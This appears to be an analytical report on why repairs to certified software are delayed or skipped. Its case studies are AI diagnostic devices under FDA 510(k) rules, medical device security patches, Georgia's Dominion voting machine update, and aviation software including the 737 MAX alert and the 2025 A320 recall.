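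So updating a model is not always better than leaving it alone. If a company had trained its product at Stanford and retrained it for Boston, the new version would have performed much worse at Stanford than the old one. Tests run only in Boston would not have shown the problem. Revalidation therefore has to include the hospitals where the old version already worked, which makes it more expensive.

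The size of the loss depends on how the researchers retrained the model. They adjusted all its parameters using only X-rays from the new hospital. González and colleagues explain that a model trained further on only new cases adapts too strongly to them and loses much of what it had learned, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Mixing some old images in with the new ones has reduced the problem. A company that did this would probably lose less than 0.176, but it would need to still have the old images and the right to use them. The three institutions also reported disease differently, so some of the changes in AUC may come from inconsistent labels.

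Individual copies of the network differed by up to 0.056 in AUC because of their random starting points alone, so a small gain from retraining a single network could be due to chance.

The experiment did not follow any hospital over time, so it did not measure drift. Its results suggest that retraining is most attractive when a model performs very badly at a hospital and the new version is used only there. They give much less support for sending every customer a new version whenever new data arrive.

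### Adverse event reports and recalls

A maker cannot decide whether to repair a flaw until somebody notices it. According to Wu and colleagues, the FDA does not require makers of 510(k) devices to monitor performance after clearance, so performance at new hospitals often goes unreported. The prospect of filing a new application may also discourage makers from looking for flaws, since finding one is less useful to a company that does not want to pay for the repair.

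Makers and hospitals report adverse events and malfunctions to the FDA. Li and colleagues found 1,852 such reports for AI devices by mid-2025 and used a language model to classify nearly all of them. The most common problem was an incorrect or imprecise result. Defective components ranked second in the language model's coding, partly because of faulty probes on one ultrasound system. These reports are unlikely to capture gradual decline well, because a model that misses a few more tumours each year may never cause a specific incident to report.

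The study also found that devices whose predicate had been recalled got their first adverse event report at about 6.5 times the rate of other devices (95% confidence interval 3.4 to 12). In the United States, a recall can mean correcting a device in use as well as removing it. New versions may inherit flaws from old ones, or popular product lines may have more recalls and more reports because more hospitals use them. Li and colleagues call the analysis exploratory and warn that under-reporting may bias it.

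Their results on software changes call for similar caution. Devices whose summaries described a major change to the algorithm or software had no clearly higher rate of software problem reports, but they had nearly four times the rate of hardware problem reports. A change in an algorithm is unlikely to break hardware, so these devices probably differed from the rest in other ways, and the software result offers only limited reassurance about updates.

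A recall does not exempt the repair from review. If the correction restores the original specification, the maker probably needs no new 510(k), but if it alters the device, the FDA may require one. A company that recalls a model for missing a certain kind of fracture may therefore have a retrained version ready and still have to wait months before shipping it. In the meantime it can warn users or withdraw the product. González and colleagues take the stricter view that a hospital that finds a model has deteriorated must stop using it until an update arrives.

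### Whether regulation explains the low rate

González and colleagues argue, plausibly, that small start-ups that sell through larger companies' platforms struggle with the cost of re-approval and may put off updates for too long. But Wu and colleagues do not name any maker that knew its model performed badly and held back a better one because of that cost.

Their own figures are evidence that the cost of review alone doesn't explain why makers rarely retrain their models. The makers of the other 95 updated devices went through FDA review again, often to add a new function. If the cost of review were prohibitive, these updates would be rare too. Wu and colleagues conclude that makers have a much stronger economic incentive to attract customers with new features than to improve the original model. Makers can gain sales from a new feature, while most of the harm from a missed diagnosis falls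 on other people.

The regulator may still be partly responsible. Revenue from a new feature can cover a review cost that would be too high for a repair that brings in no money, so cheaper review might lead to more retraining even if it had little effect on new features.

Few makers reported including a retrained model when they applied to add a new feature, though doing so would have meant no second fee and perhaps little extra delay. This is stronger evidence that something other than the review discourages retraining. However, some makers may have retrained their models and left it out of their summaries, which is quite possible for the 22 devices with vague descriptions.

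One possible explanation is the expense of retraining, which requires a company to acquire new images, pay experts to label them, and pay for computing. Wu and colleagues also point to weak demand. When they wrote, hospitals had widely adopted very few AI products and the ways of paying for them were underdeveloped, so a company with few customers might not be able to afford regular maintenance. Better accuracy also does not always benefit patients. Earlier mammography software improved detection in clinical evaluations, but later studies found limited benefits, partly because of how clinicians interacted with it. These explanations are all reasonable, but the study did not measure how much any of them contributed.

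Comparing countries gives little indication of how often companies would retrain similar products if they needed no approval. Europe, too, required makers to get re-approval for updates until recently. China requires them to lock an algorithm after it goes on sale unless the regulator approves a modification, according to *A decade of review in global regulation and research* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025).

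When a company sells one version of a model everywhere, retraining could improve accuracy at one hospital and reduce it more at another, which would discourage some retraining under any rules. The company could avoid this by giving each hospital its own version, but Wu and colleagues say the 510(k) rules did not allow retraining for individual sites. Regulation is probably an obstacle to this kind of repair, and Wu and colleagues recommend letting makers deploy several models under a single device. Even if the FDA allowed this, the company would still have to collect data and test its model at every hospital, so many small hospitals might never get their own version.

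## Repairs available but not installed: hospital devices and Georgia's voting machines

A maker who retrains a diagnostic model usually needs a new clearance, so it is hard to separate the effect of the FDA's review from everything else that discourages retraining. Two other cases make this easier. Security patches for hospital equipment usually need no review, though some people in the industry seem to think they do. A repair for voting machines in the U.S. state of Georgia received federal certification in March 2023, but the state had still not installed it statewide by October 2026.

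### When a security patch needs FDA review

According to the FDA's *Postmarket Management of Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2016), the agency typically does not need to review routine security patches before manufacturers release them. To decide whether a patch is routine, the manufacturer estimates how easily an attacker could exploit the flaw and how badly an attack could injure a patient. If the remaining risk is acceptably low, the FDA calls it controlled and treats the patch as routine. Only physical harm to patients counts, so a patch that just stops a leak of medical records is routine too.

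In one of the FDA's examples, the Department of Homeland Security tells a manufacturer that its device has an open, unused communication port. An attacker would need physical access to load software onto the device, so the risk is controlled. The manufacturer can close the port without applying to the FDA or reporting the change.

If the risk to patients is unacceptable, the maker must report the flaw and should repair it as quickly as possible. The FDA doesn't intend to enforce the reporting rule if there are no known deaths or serious injuries and the maker belongs to a group that shares threat information, warns customers within 30 days, and distributes a tested repair within 60. Missing those deadlines therefore means more paperwork for the maker. Some security changes do need a new application because they significantly alter the device. Moving to a different operating system might,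 for example, since it can affect functions unrelated to security.

This advice is still current. The FDA issued new cybersecurity guidance in early 2026, which Bloomberg Government's *FDA Cyber Guidance Sets Priorities for Medical Device Companies* (2026) describes as a supplement to the earlier document.

### The belief that patches need recertification

An undated FDA fact sheet lists several myths about medical devices, including that manufacturers can't update them for cybersecurity and that hospitals can't patch them. MedTech Intelligence, a trade publication, describes the first myth as the belief that manufacturers can't make such updates "without going to FDA for re-certification". Suzanne Schwartz, an official at the FDA's device centre, responded that the agency regards these changes as "akin to device enhancements", with some exceptions.

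The FDA keeps correcting this belief, which suggests that some people hold it. But neither source measures how common it is, or identifies a patch that a maker or hospital held back because of it. Some makers that don't want to pay for testing a patch may also use the belief as an excuse, telling customers that the FDA is holding up the patch.

The belief is also partly true. The FDA requires makers to validate every software change, including security patches, to check that it works and does not create other risks. Makers are usually wrong only in thinking that the FDA must also approve the patch. Where this mistake delays patches, a looser rule would not help, because the existing rule already allows most of them without approval. Clearer advice might help, especially for makers who can't tell whether their change is one of the exceptions that need approval.

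### The duty to supply patches

American law now requires many medical device makers to supply patches. Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act took effect on 29 March 2023 and covers devices that contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. The U.S. Code's *Ensuring cybersecurity of devices* requires anyone who applies to sell such a device to give the FDA a plan for finding and addressing vulnerabilities after it goes on sale. The maker must also list the device's software components, which helps show whether a newly discovered flaw in someone else's code affects the device.

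How quickly makers must patch a vulnerability depends on how dangerous it is. They must address known unacceptable vulnerabilities on a "reasonably justified regular cycle", so they can save up these repairs for a planned release. For critical vulnerabilities that could cause uncontrolled risks, they must provide a patch as soon as possible, outside the regular cycle. This is close to the best policy under the batching model.

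The law requires manufacturers to make patches available, but it does not require hospitals to install them. The duty also begins only when a manufacturer submits an application, so an older device that needs no new application is apparently exempt, though the FDA keeps its other powers over such devices. This mild form of grandfathering probably does little to discourage security patches, because most of them need no application and so would not bring an old device under the new duty.

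### From the patch to the hospital

A hospital usually depends on the device maker for a patch, and the maker may depend on a software supplier. In 2022 the FDA warned about flaws in Axeda, remote-access software built into numerous medical devices by several companies. Its supplier, PTC, told device makers to upgrade. Each maker was responsible for checking that the new version worked safely in its own products before hospitals could install it. The FDA accepts that hospitals may need to patch devices themselves, but it recommends that they work closely with the maker and assess the risks of any change. A hospital that can't assess those risks alone may in practice have to wait for the maker's permission.

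Software alone can't fix some devices. The FDA's *Cybersecurity* page describes flaws in a Fresenius Kabi system of infusion pumps, which deliver drugs and fluids to patients. The company wrote new software, but about 1,200 pumps also needed hardware changes, and it told hospitals to rely on temporary measures until replacements arrived. In 2019 the FDA recommended that patients replace certain Medtronic insulin pumps altogether. Hospitals and patients with such devices have to wait for new equipment or pay for it, even if the regulator approves software easily.

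The FDA knew of no injuries or deaths from cyberattacks in the cases on its list, and of no deliberate attack on specific devices in clinical use. Hospitals may therefore see little immediate benefit in patching, particularly if it takes equipment away from patients or staff away from other work. These reasons for delay are plausible, but the FDA's alerts don't record how many hospitals installed each patch or why others didn't.

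### The flaws in Georgia's voting machines

Georgia is a much better documented case of one operator's decision. In 2019 the state bought a voting system from Dominion Voting Systems, now called Liberty Vote, for $107 million. Voters choose candidates on a touchscreen called the ImageCast X, which prints a paper ballot with the choices in text and in a QR code. A separate scanner counts the votes from the QR code.

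In September 2020 a federal court let the plaintiffs in a lawsuit against the state test one of the touchscreens. J. Alex Halderman, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, and Drew Springall of Auburn University spent about 12 person-weeks looking for ways to attack it. The most serious flaw they found was in how the touchscreens load ballots. Before an election, workers prepare ballot files on a county's central computer and carry them to each touchscreen on a USB stick. An attacker who got into the central computer could alter a file so that it installed malicious software on every touchscreen in the county. That software could change the QR code alone, or both the QR code and the printed text.

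The two researchers filed their report under seal on 1 July 2021, and the state's lawyers received it then. Dominion got it only after a court order that December, and the federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) received it in February 2022. On 3 June 2022 CISA confirmed the findings in a public advisory, listing nine vulnerabilities and urging officials to mitigate them as soon as possible.

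The US Election Assistance Commission (EAC), which certifies voting systems, found that the nine known vulnerabilities in the touchscreens did not breach the standard under which it had certified the machines. This was partly because the standard did not require laboratories to try to break into them. The EAC left the certificate in place and offered to speed up its handling of any patch. It planned to require break-in tests under a newer standard.

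Dominion's repaired version, Democracy Suite 5.17, entered federal testing in October 2022, and the EAC certified it about five months later, on 16 March 2023. Halderman could not say whether the repairs worked, because he and Springall had no access to the new version.

### Georgia's reasons for waiting

In 2023 Georgia told the court that it would not install the new version until after the November 2024 presidential election. A spokesperson for Secretary of State Brad Raffensperger called the upgrade "a massive undertaking", as Cohen and Lyngaas reported in *Georgia won't update vulnerable Dominion software until after 2024 election*. The state had nearly 24,000 voting machines in 159 counties, according to the Washington Examiner's *Election security at center of voting software debate following recommendations to update*.

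AJC's *Georgia officials defend timetable for election software update* (2023) reports further details that state officials gave at a meeting in June. They had only recently begun to evaluate the new version and expected this to take months. The software did not yet work with the tablets that Georgia's poll workers used to check in voters. Counties would also need to upgrade their central computers, perhaps at substantial cost. The officials wanted to see how the version performed that August in a few Ohio counties, the first to use it in an election. One of those counties had already decided to return to an older version so that it could keep its check-in tablets. Georgia planned to follow with its own trial in local elections in November. The deputy election director doubted that the state could then be ready in time for the presidential primary in March.

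Officials also argued that the flaws posed little danger in practice. Dominion had hired MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, to assess six attacks described in the report. MITRE concluded that five could affect only a statistically insignificant number of votes on one device at a time, and that controls on access to the equipment offset the sixth. It called the attacks "operationally infeasible". The state promised "health checks" in every county to verify that nobody had changed the software.

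The practical objections were specific, and the Ohio county's decision supports at least one of them. A rushed update can also create new flaws. Halderman himself blames a botched Dominion update, which Georgia had installed earlier, for one weakness that lets anyone with a keyboard exit the voting program and open the touchscreen's settings. Georgia had good reason to test the new version before using it in a presidential election.

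### The critics' replies

The case for relying on safeguards was weaker. MITRE had no access to the machines or their software and assumed counties strictly controlled access to both. But in January 2021, local officials in Georgia's Coffee County had let outsiders copy the election software, which then circulated widely. More than 25 experts asked MITRE to retract its report.

Halderman also argued that the health checks would fail against a serious attack because they relied on each machine's software to confirm its own integrity, and malicious software could report a false result. At best, the check would confirm that a machine was running the version with the known flaws. He added that the state had given attackers about 18 months to prepare by announcing the delay.

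Paper ballots offer better protection, though not against every attack. If malicious software changes only the QR code, officials can detect the change by comparing the count with the printed text. Halderman thought in 2023 that Georgia's audits were too weak to do this reliably, but the state later improved them. Niesse (2025) reports in *With midterms looming, Georgia fails to make election security upgrades* that after the 2024 election the state scanned the text on all 5.3 million ballots and found 87 discrepancies, almost all from unclear marks on absentee ballots.

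An audit can't catch software that changes the text and the QR code together, because the paper itself is then wrong and only the voter could notice. When Halderman and his students ran a mock election on machines that altered one vote on every ballot, about 6% of voters reported the error. The audits are good evidence that nobody changed QR codes in 2024, but they don't remove the flaw.

Nobody has found evidence that an attacker exploited these vulnerabilities in a Georgia election. Investigations and recounts refuted claims that Dominion's machines were used to steal the 2020 election from Donald Trump, but those claims made it harder to discuss the machines' real flaws on their merits.

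### What Georgia did after 2024

In June 2023 the State Election Board rejected a petition to speed up the update, as the Georgia Recorder reported. Raffensperger later approved the new version for a trial in five counties, but the statewide installation planned for after the 2024 election never happened.

In 2025 Secretary of State Raffensperger's office asked the legislature for $15 million to upgrade the software but did not get it. Lawmakers had also ordered the removal of QR codes from ballots by July 2026, at an estimated cost of $66 million, and they didn't fund that either. Niesse reports that they were unwilling to spend tens of millions of dollars on a system they planned to replace within a few years. In 2026 Raffensperger's office did not ask for the money, according to Groves (2026), in *Georgia passed on election upgrades. A Princeton researcher exploited weakness in system*.

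The lawmakers' reasoning follows the simple repair model, in which a repair is worth less when the product has fewer years left. Under this model, delay can justify more delay. If Georgia retires the machines at the start of 2028, installing the update for $15 million as soon as the EAC certified it would have cost about $3 million per year of remaining use. By October 2026, the same installation would have cost about $12 million per year.

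#### A privacy flaw that became easier to exploit

Version 5.17 also repaired a flaw in Dominion's ballot scanners that could reveal how people had voted. Georgia officials had known of such a problem since 2022 but mostly dismissed it as too complicated to exploit. In 2026 Max Springer, a Princeton University researcher, used AI to search public election records and identified with fair certainty how more than 2,200 people in two counties had voted in the May primaries. Springer said that large language models had made such attacks possible for many people without programming skills.

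The flaw can't change an election result, but it could compromise the secret ballot that Georgia's constitution requires. As AI models improved, the potential harm from leaving the flaw in place grew, even though the machines had not changed. An operator who assesses a flaw only once, when it is hard to exploit, may therefore badly underestimate the harm from delaying a fix.

As a workaround, the state told counties to remove some of the data Springer had used and to refuse certain records requests, and it worked with vendors to scramble records before publication. Officials said this was adequate given the lack of money for an upgrade, while some advocates thought it didn't go far enough. The workaround also leaves less information for people who want to check an election themselves.

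#### The attempt to force an update

In late September 2026 the State Election Board, which had refused to hurry the update three years earlier, voted to require it. According to WSB-TV's *Georgia election board votes to change software for voting machines* (2026), records of the vote show that the vendor had offered the patch for free. The $15 million estimate is consistent with that offer because it was for sending technicians to install upgrades on tens of thousands of touchscreens and thousands of scanners.

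By then it was too late for the November election. The secretary of state's lawyer had told the board in August that counties were building their ballots. Groves reported in *Georgia board asks Trump administration to investigate voting machines* (2026) that election officials and voting experts said in early October that nobody could complete the upgrades in time. The only Democrat on the board saw the board's appeal for federal help as a bad-faith attempt to prepare a challenge to the results.

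### How much of the delay came from certification

Georgia had the experts' report for more than five years before October 2026. Federal testing and certification took about five months of that time, and the EAC had offered to hurry. Even an instant federal decision would not have put the repair on Georgia's machines, because the state did not install it in the more than three and a half years after certification.

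Revalidation caused part of the remaining delay, because Georgia had to evaluate the new version, run its own trial and check that it worked with other equipment. Tuberculosis programmes do similar acceptance testing when their X-ray software changes. Revalidation helps explain why the state waited through the 2024 election, but not why it left the repair uninstalled afterwards. The best evidence for that period is the budget request that the legislature did not fund, which suggests that the reasons were the cost of installation and the plan to replace the machines.

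Other states offer some support for this reading. Colorado, Michigan and Washington had the same federal certifier as Georgia, and they approved upgrades to their Dominion software before the 2024 election. But Colorado said it did not use the software package Halderman had tested, and it updates its systems every two years anyway. In Washington, only one of 39 counties used Dominion's system. The comparison suggests that upgrades are easier for states with fewer machines or a regular schedule, though it can't show how much each factor matters.

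Halderman proposes that the EAC withdraw certification from vulnerable versions once a repair is available, so that states have a stronger reason to install it. That would make the old version harder to keep, but it would not fund the technicians. Georgia's experience with QR codes shows the risk of requiring a change without funding it. The legislature set a deadline for removing the codes but provided no money, and in June 2026 it had to postpone the deadline to January 2028 so that the state could hold its November election on its existing machines.

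## Aircraft software: the 737 MAX alert, recorded defects and the A320 recall

Aviation regulators can order repairs, unlike the federal agency that certified the repair for Georgia's voting machines but could not make the state install it. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) approve aircraft software before airlines fly with it. If they later find it unsafe, they can issue an airworthiness directive, a binding order to repair the aircraft, restrict its use or ground it. They also approve aircraft whose software has known defects, as long as the maker has recorded the defects and shown that they are tolerable. As a result, aircraft makers have put off some repairs for years and made others within days.

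### Changing certified software

Regulators approve software as part of an aircraft or a piece of equipment, and each version has its own part number. To show that software is fit for approval, makers usually follow DO-178C, a standard the American body RTCA published in 2011. It sorts software into five levels by the worst failure a fault could cause. Level A covers catastrophic failures, which would normally destroy the aircraft. Levels B, C and D cover hazardous, major and minor failures, and Level E covers software that cannot affect safety. A major failure would significantly reduce safety margins or add a lot to the pilots' work. The more serious the possible failure, the more the maker has to test and document.

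Before changing approved software, engineers carry out an impact analysis. They check whether the change undermines the earlier safety assessment and trace which other requirements and code it affects. They also check how it affects the data passed between components and the order in which code runs, and whether the computer still has enough time and memory.

The maker must then verify the whole affected area again, which can be much larger than the edited code. At Level A, the tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Suppose an alert appears when two sensors differ by more than 10 degrees and have done so for more than 10 seconds. Those two conditions need at least three tests: one with both true, one with only the first true, and one with only the second true. In general, n conditions need at least n + 1 tests, so adding a third condition to the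 alert might require only one more test.

A small change to a simple decision can therefore be cheap to test. But the tests check the code against its written requirements, so they can all pass even if an engineer adds a condition that doesn't belong and also writes it into the requirements.

US rules also divide changes into minor and major. A minor change has no appreciable effect on the aircraft's weight, balance, strength, reliability, operation or anything else that affects its airworthiness. All other changes are major. The maker can approve a minor change by a method it has agreed with the FAA, without first sending the agency its evidence. For a major change, it must submit evidence and get approval. The maker needs the impact analysis and the tests either way, so classifying a change as minor mainly avoids the outside review. The FAA often delegates much of that review to the maker's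 own employees.

### Known defects at the time of approval

Developers record each defect they find in a problem report, and close the report once they have reviewed the repair and confirmed that it works. A report that is still open when the regulator approves the product is called an open problem report. The FAA's circular AC 20-189, *Management of Open Problem Reports (OPRs)* (2022), explains how makers should handle these reports for electronic systems that could contribute to a major, hazardous or catastrophic failure. The circular is guidance rather than law, and EASA has a matching document.

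Makers should sort open reports into at least four classes, putting each report in the most serious class that fits. The examples in this table are invented.

| Class | Meaning | Example | What the maker should explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significant | Could lead to a major, hazardous or catastrophic failure, or affect compliance with operating rules | A display can freeze and show an old altitude | Why the effect on safety is acceptable, and any limits on use |
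| Functional | Affects a function, but less seriously | A maintenance screen shows the wrong unit | What keeps the effect on safety minor or absent, and any limits on use |
| Process | Somebody did not follow the development process, with no possible effect on safety or function | A required review had too few reviewers | How far the process fell short, and why the error is harmless |
| Life Cycle Data | A fault in the documentation, not linked to any fault in the process | A test record gives the wrong date | Why the error is harmless |

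The maker should resolve a Significant defect before approval unless there is sufficient mitigation or another justification for accepting its effect on safety. A workaround can therefore replace a repair, and it can also move a defect into a lower class. But a company that relies on another company's workaround has to confirm it with that company. If a supplier can't tell whether a defect is Significant or Functional because that depends on the aircraft, the supplier should call it Significant.

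The maker should summarise its open reports for the affected stakeholders, and for the regulator on request. For each report, the summary gives the affected part, a description the recipients can understand, the conditions in which the problem occurs, its class and any known links with other open reports. The FAA lists stakeholders at four levels, from a single piece of hardware or software up to the whole aircraft. Airlines and pilots aren't on the list, though they might learn of a defect through a restriction on the aircraft's use.

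The circular also sets no deadline for makers to close open reports. A Functional defect can wait for the next large release, so the maker can save up repairs without holding up an approval. Recording the defect lets other developers design around it, and deferring the repair avoids rushing a risky change into the software just before approval. However, these lists, like companies' internal bug records, are not normally open to outsiders.

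### The 737 MAX alert

A 2020 report by the US House Transportation Committee made public how Boeing found that an alert on the 737 MAX did not work and put off repairing it. The committee reconstructed these events from emails, problem reports and letters.

The angle of attack is the angle between an aircraft's wings and the oncoming air, and if it gets too high, the wings stall. The MAX has a sensor for this angle on each side. An alert was supposed to appear on the pilots' displays if the two sensors disagreed by more than 10 degrees for more than 10 seconds. Boeing made the alert standard on every MAX. It also sold an optional dial that showed the angle itself, and fewer than 20% of the aircraft had this dial.

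#### A repair that disabled the alert

Rockwell Collins, now Collins Aerospace, wrote the display software to Boeing's requirements. In January 2014, Boeing required the alert to depend on the optional dial. That November, after Collins asked for clarification, Boeing decided it should not, and Collins delivered versions without the link in early 2015.

Boeing then reported a different bug, in which the alert could appear alongside a flag meaning that one side had no valid sensor reading, when comparing the two sides was meaningless. Collins fixed this in July 2015 by making the software check that the dial was on display before showing the alert, which disabled the alert on every aircraft without the dial. Boeing tested the new software, found the flag problem gone, and closed the report two weeks later.

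The repair had therefore caused a regression, which reached the aircraft because Boeing retested only the reported bug. This was cheaper than an impact analysis, but an impact analysis should have caught the mistake by tracing the change back to Boeing's decision, only eight months earlier, to reject the link with the dial.

The FAA certified the MAX in March 2017. That August, three months after its first passenger flights, Boeing discovered during tests that most of the alerts did not work.

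#### Boeing's decision to wait

Boeing reviewed the fault and concluded that it did not harm safety, so it decided the repair could wait for the next display software update, planned for 2020, when the larger MAX 10 was due to enter service. An authorised representative, a Boeing employee who does certification work on the FAA's behalf, agreed. Boeing recorded the decision in a certification document in September 2017 and confirmed it to Collins in November.

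An operator who follows the batching formula saves up repairs in much the same way. But Boeing kept building aircraft while the repair was pending. By the time a Lion Air MAX crashed in Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people, Boeing had delivered about 200 aircraft with alerts that did not work. Each of them would need the new software, so the cost of installing the repair was growing, which the simple formula does not account for.

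Boeing also kept the fault from its customers. In an October 2017 email, one employee argued for a bulletin telling pilots what they might be missing. A colleague preferred a less formal notice, because Boeing did not consider the fault a safety issue and pilots had no procedure for it. Boeing prepared the notice but never sent it. Ten months later, it gave Lion Air's parent company a manual that still described a working alert. Boeing told the FAA about the fault only after the crash.

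The House Transportation Committee's chapter on the alert cites no document in which Boeing gives the cost or delay of recertification as a reason for waiting. Boeing's stated reason was that the fault did not affect safety. That could explain the delay even if approval had been free, since Boeing would have had little reason to hurry. The decision to wait for a planned update would also fit a wish to avoid a separate round of testing and approval, but it would fit equally well with a wish to spare engineers the work or to avoid asking airlines to install two updates.

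Once Boeing gave the repair priority, it took 103 days to get from revised requirements to certified software. Boeing sent Collins the requirements on 14 November 2018, and the FAA certified the new software on 25 February 2019. Public figures for how long such a change takes are rare, and this one may be unusually short because Boeing and the FAA were both under pressure after the crash. Even so, certification alone cannot explain a planned wait of nearly three years.

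#### A certificate that required the repair

Certification should have pushed Boeing to repair the alert sooner. In July 2019 Daniel Elwell, then acting head of the FAA, told the committee that safety rules did not require such an alert. But once the FAA had approved a design that included it, every MAX had to have a working one. Boeing was therefore delivering aircraft that did not match their certified design. It should have repaired the alert or sought approval for a design without it.

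The committee knew of no penalty the FAA had imposed on Boeing for this. A certificate gives a maker little reason to repair a flaw if the maker can keep quiet about it and expects no punishment when it becomes known. At a hearing in October 2019, Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, admitted the company had made a mistake. John Hamilton, the chief engineer of its commercial aircraft division, was not sure why Boeing had not told customers.

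#### The alert and the crashes

After the Lion Air crash, a Boeing safety board again concluded that the fault was not a safety issue. In February 2019 an FAA review board found that the missing alert "did not represent an unsafe condition". A second MAX crashed in Ethiopia in March. Neither airline had bought the dial, so the alert did not work on either aircraft.

In both crashes, faulty readings from one sensor led a flight control system called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. The Lion Air sensor was wrong by 21 degrees, more than enough to trigger a working alert. Indonesian investigators concluded that the lack of an alert made the crew less aware of what was happening. The same aircraft had similar trouble on its previous flight, and an alert then might have helped mechanics find the bad sensor.

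But nobody can say that a working alert would have prevented either crash. Boeing had not designed the alert to prompt any particular action by the crew, and MCAS would have acted on the false reading whether or not the alert appeared.

### Deferred repairs with a deadline

Boeing had tied the repair to an aircraft it expected in 2020, which the FAA had still not certified by mid-October 2026. Much of that delay resulted from the crashes, so it is a poor guide to how long the alert would otherwise have stayed broken. Still, a repair that depends on another product's schedule can run very late without anyone deciding to delay it.

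A regulator can stop a manufacturer from putting off repairs indefinitely by setting a deadline. The stall management computer on the smaller MAX 7 did not meet some certification requirements on lightning and radiation. FlightGlobal reported that the FAA granted an exemption so that it could certify the aircraft, but required MAX 7s in service to have an updated computer by 1 March 2027. Boeing planned to develop the update as part of its work on the MAX 10 and then install it on other versions, so it could still group repairs together, but only until the deadline.

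The whole MAX family also faces deadlines for certain safety enhancements, according to the FAA's *InFO 25008* (2025), a notice to airlines. One year after the FAA certifies the MAX 10, the agency can no longer approve newly built MAX aircraft without them. Three years after that certification, nobody may fly an older MAX without them. This is grandfathering with an end date, but the date depends on when the FAA certifies the MAX 10.

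### Restarting aircraft as a workaround

Some faults have such an easy workaround that a repair is less urgent. In 2015 the FAA issued a directive on the Boeing 787 because an aircraft that stayed powered on for 248 days could lose all AC power. A software counter in the generator control units would overflow, putting them all into a protective mode at once.

The fault probably came from counting time in hundredths of a second. A signed 32-bit number can count up to about 2³¹, and

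2³¹ / (100 × 60 × 60 × 24) ≈ 248.6 days

The FAA ordered airlines to switch off the aircraft's power at regular intervals, which it described as an interim measure while Boeing developed new software. In 2020 it ordered regular restarts of the 787 because of another fault. After 51 days of continuous power, that fault could stop the aircraft from detecting out-of-date flight data.

EASA issued a similar order for the Airbus A350 in 2017. Some of the A350's systems could lose contact with its data network after 149 hours of continuous power, so airlines had to restart the aircraft before then. By 2019 they could install an Airbus software update instead.

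A restart needs no new code, so it cannot cause a regression. Airlines could begin restarting their aircraft while the makers were still writing and testing a repair. A restart also costs little if an airline can fit it into maintenance it would do anyway. But the airline has to keep restarting the aircraft for as long as the fault remains, and one missed restart can expose an aircraft to the fault. The directives themselves are not evidence that Boeing or Airbus delayed a repair to avoid certification.

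### Airlines that kept the older version

Some airlines have stayed on an old software version because they think the new one is worse. The 737's flight management computer guides the aircraft along its planned route. *FAA finds Boeing 737 software issue isn't a safety hazard* (Johnsson, 2026) describes a fault in U14, the computer's newest software. If pilots change the programmed route after a missed approach, in which they abandon a landing and climb away, the autopilot can stop following the planned vertical path and switch to a simpler mode.

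The Canadian airline WestJet reported the fault to Boeing in November 2024. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Airlines may refuse delivery as FAA to certify Boeing jet* (2026), which relied on reports in the aviation press, Boeing did not tell other customers until it sent airlines a bulletin in August 2026, nearly two years later. On 2 October an FAA review board decided that the fault was not a safety concern, because pilots kept full control and could see from the displays what had happened. Two weeks later the agency was preparing to certify the MAX 10 with the fault still there. It chose to circulate advice to airlines rather than order a repair.

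As with the alert, Boeing went a long time without telling most of its customers about a fault that the FAA later judged not to be unsafe. This time, though, the fault became public before the FAA had certified the MAX 10, and customers could respond. United Airlines said it would not accept new aircraft with U14. Boeing has been going back to earlier software on some new aircraft so it can keep delivering them, according to Aviation Week's *Boeing Rolling Back 737 Software To Keep MAX Deliveries Flowing*. It can do this for the MAX 8 and MAX 9, but the MAX 7 and MAX 10 run only on U14.

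US airlines had been avoiding U14 long before this fault made the news. They had run into other glitches in it and for years preferred U13, which Boeing released with the MAX in 2017, as Ostrower reported in *Why U.S. airlines balked at adopting Boeing’s latest 737 Max software versions* (2026). U13 has faults of its own, and the airlines reportedly called it the "lesser of the two evils".

In 2026, American cockpits still had software from 2017 because airlines had reportedly refused the newer version over its quality. Boeing had already produced that version and other airlines were flying with it, so the cost of certifying an update does not seem to explain the refusal. In terms of the repair model, the airlines put the expected harm from new faults, R, above the harm from the old ones. They may also have saved on testing and training by staying with U13, but nothing in the reporting suggests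 that this drove their decision.

### The A320 recall

In November 2025 regulators ordered airlines to replace a newer version of software on Airbus A320 family aircraft with an older one. The order followed an incident on 30 October, when a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancún to Newark pitched nose-down without a command from the pilots. The autopilot corrected it after four or five seconds, according to preliminary information in *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, a notice from the French accident investigator BEA. Twenty-two people had minor injuries, and the crew diverted to Tampa.

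#### What went wrong

Airbus suspected that the nose-down movement came from the elevator aileron computer, which controls the surfaces that pitch and roll the aircraft. The movement probably happened as control switched from one of these computers to another. After analysing the incident, Airbus (2025) said that intense solar radiation could corrupt data that the flight controls needed. EASA said that a software update had introduced this weakness. It warned that, in the worst case, the elevators might move without a command and overload the aircraft's structure.

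The affected version, L104, was designed to protect against loss of control in flight, according to the headline of FlightGlobal's *A320 grounding linked to software update*. The update had passed the approval process, and airlines had installed it on thousands of aircraft before the weakness became known. Verification had not caught the problem, and repeating the same tests might not have caught it either.

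#### Four weeks from incident to order

On 28 November, 29 days after the incident, Airbus told airlines to act, and EASA and the FAA issued emergency directives the same day. Airlines had to replace or modify each affected computer before the aircraft's next flight after 29 November. They could make up to three flights without passengers to get an aircraft to where mechanics could do the work.

Airbus's recall covered about 6,000 jets, more than half the A320 family worldwide, according to industry sources cited in The National's *Airbus issues major A320 recall after flight-control incident* (2025). The share was smaller in the United States, where the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) put the number of affected aircraft at about 550, out of 2,007 on the register.

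The regulators acted before investigators had reached firm conclusions about the cause, and the following July EASA still called the computer's malfunction a "possible contributing factor". The FAA issued its order without its usual public consultation and invited comments afterwards. Because the flaw could break up an aircraft, even a small chance that Airbus was right justified a few days of disruption.

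Airlines could act this quickly because an approved older version of the software already existed. RNZ (2025) reported that for about two-thirds of the affected aircraft, airlines only had to reinstall the previous software. Nobody needed to write new code, analyse its effects or repeat its verification. ch-aviation's *Airlines scramble to fix A320 flight controls issue* (2025) says the change took a few hours at most and mechanics could make it between flights. Some older aircraft needed new hardware, which takes longer.

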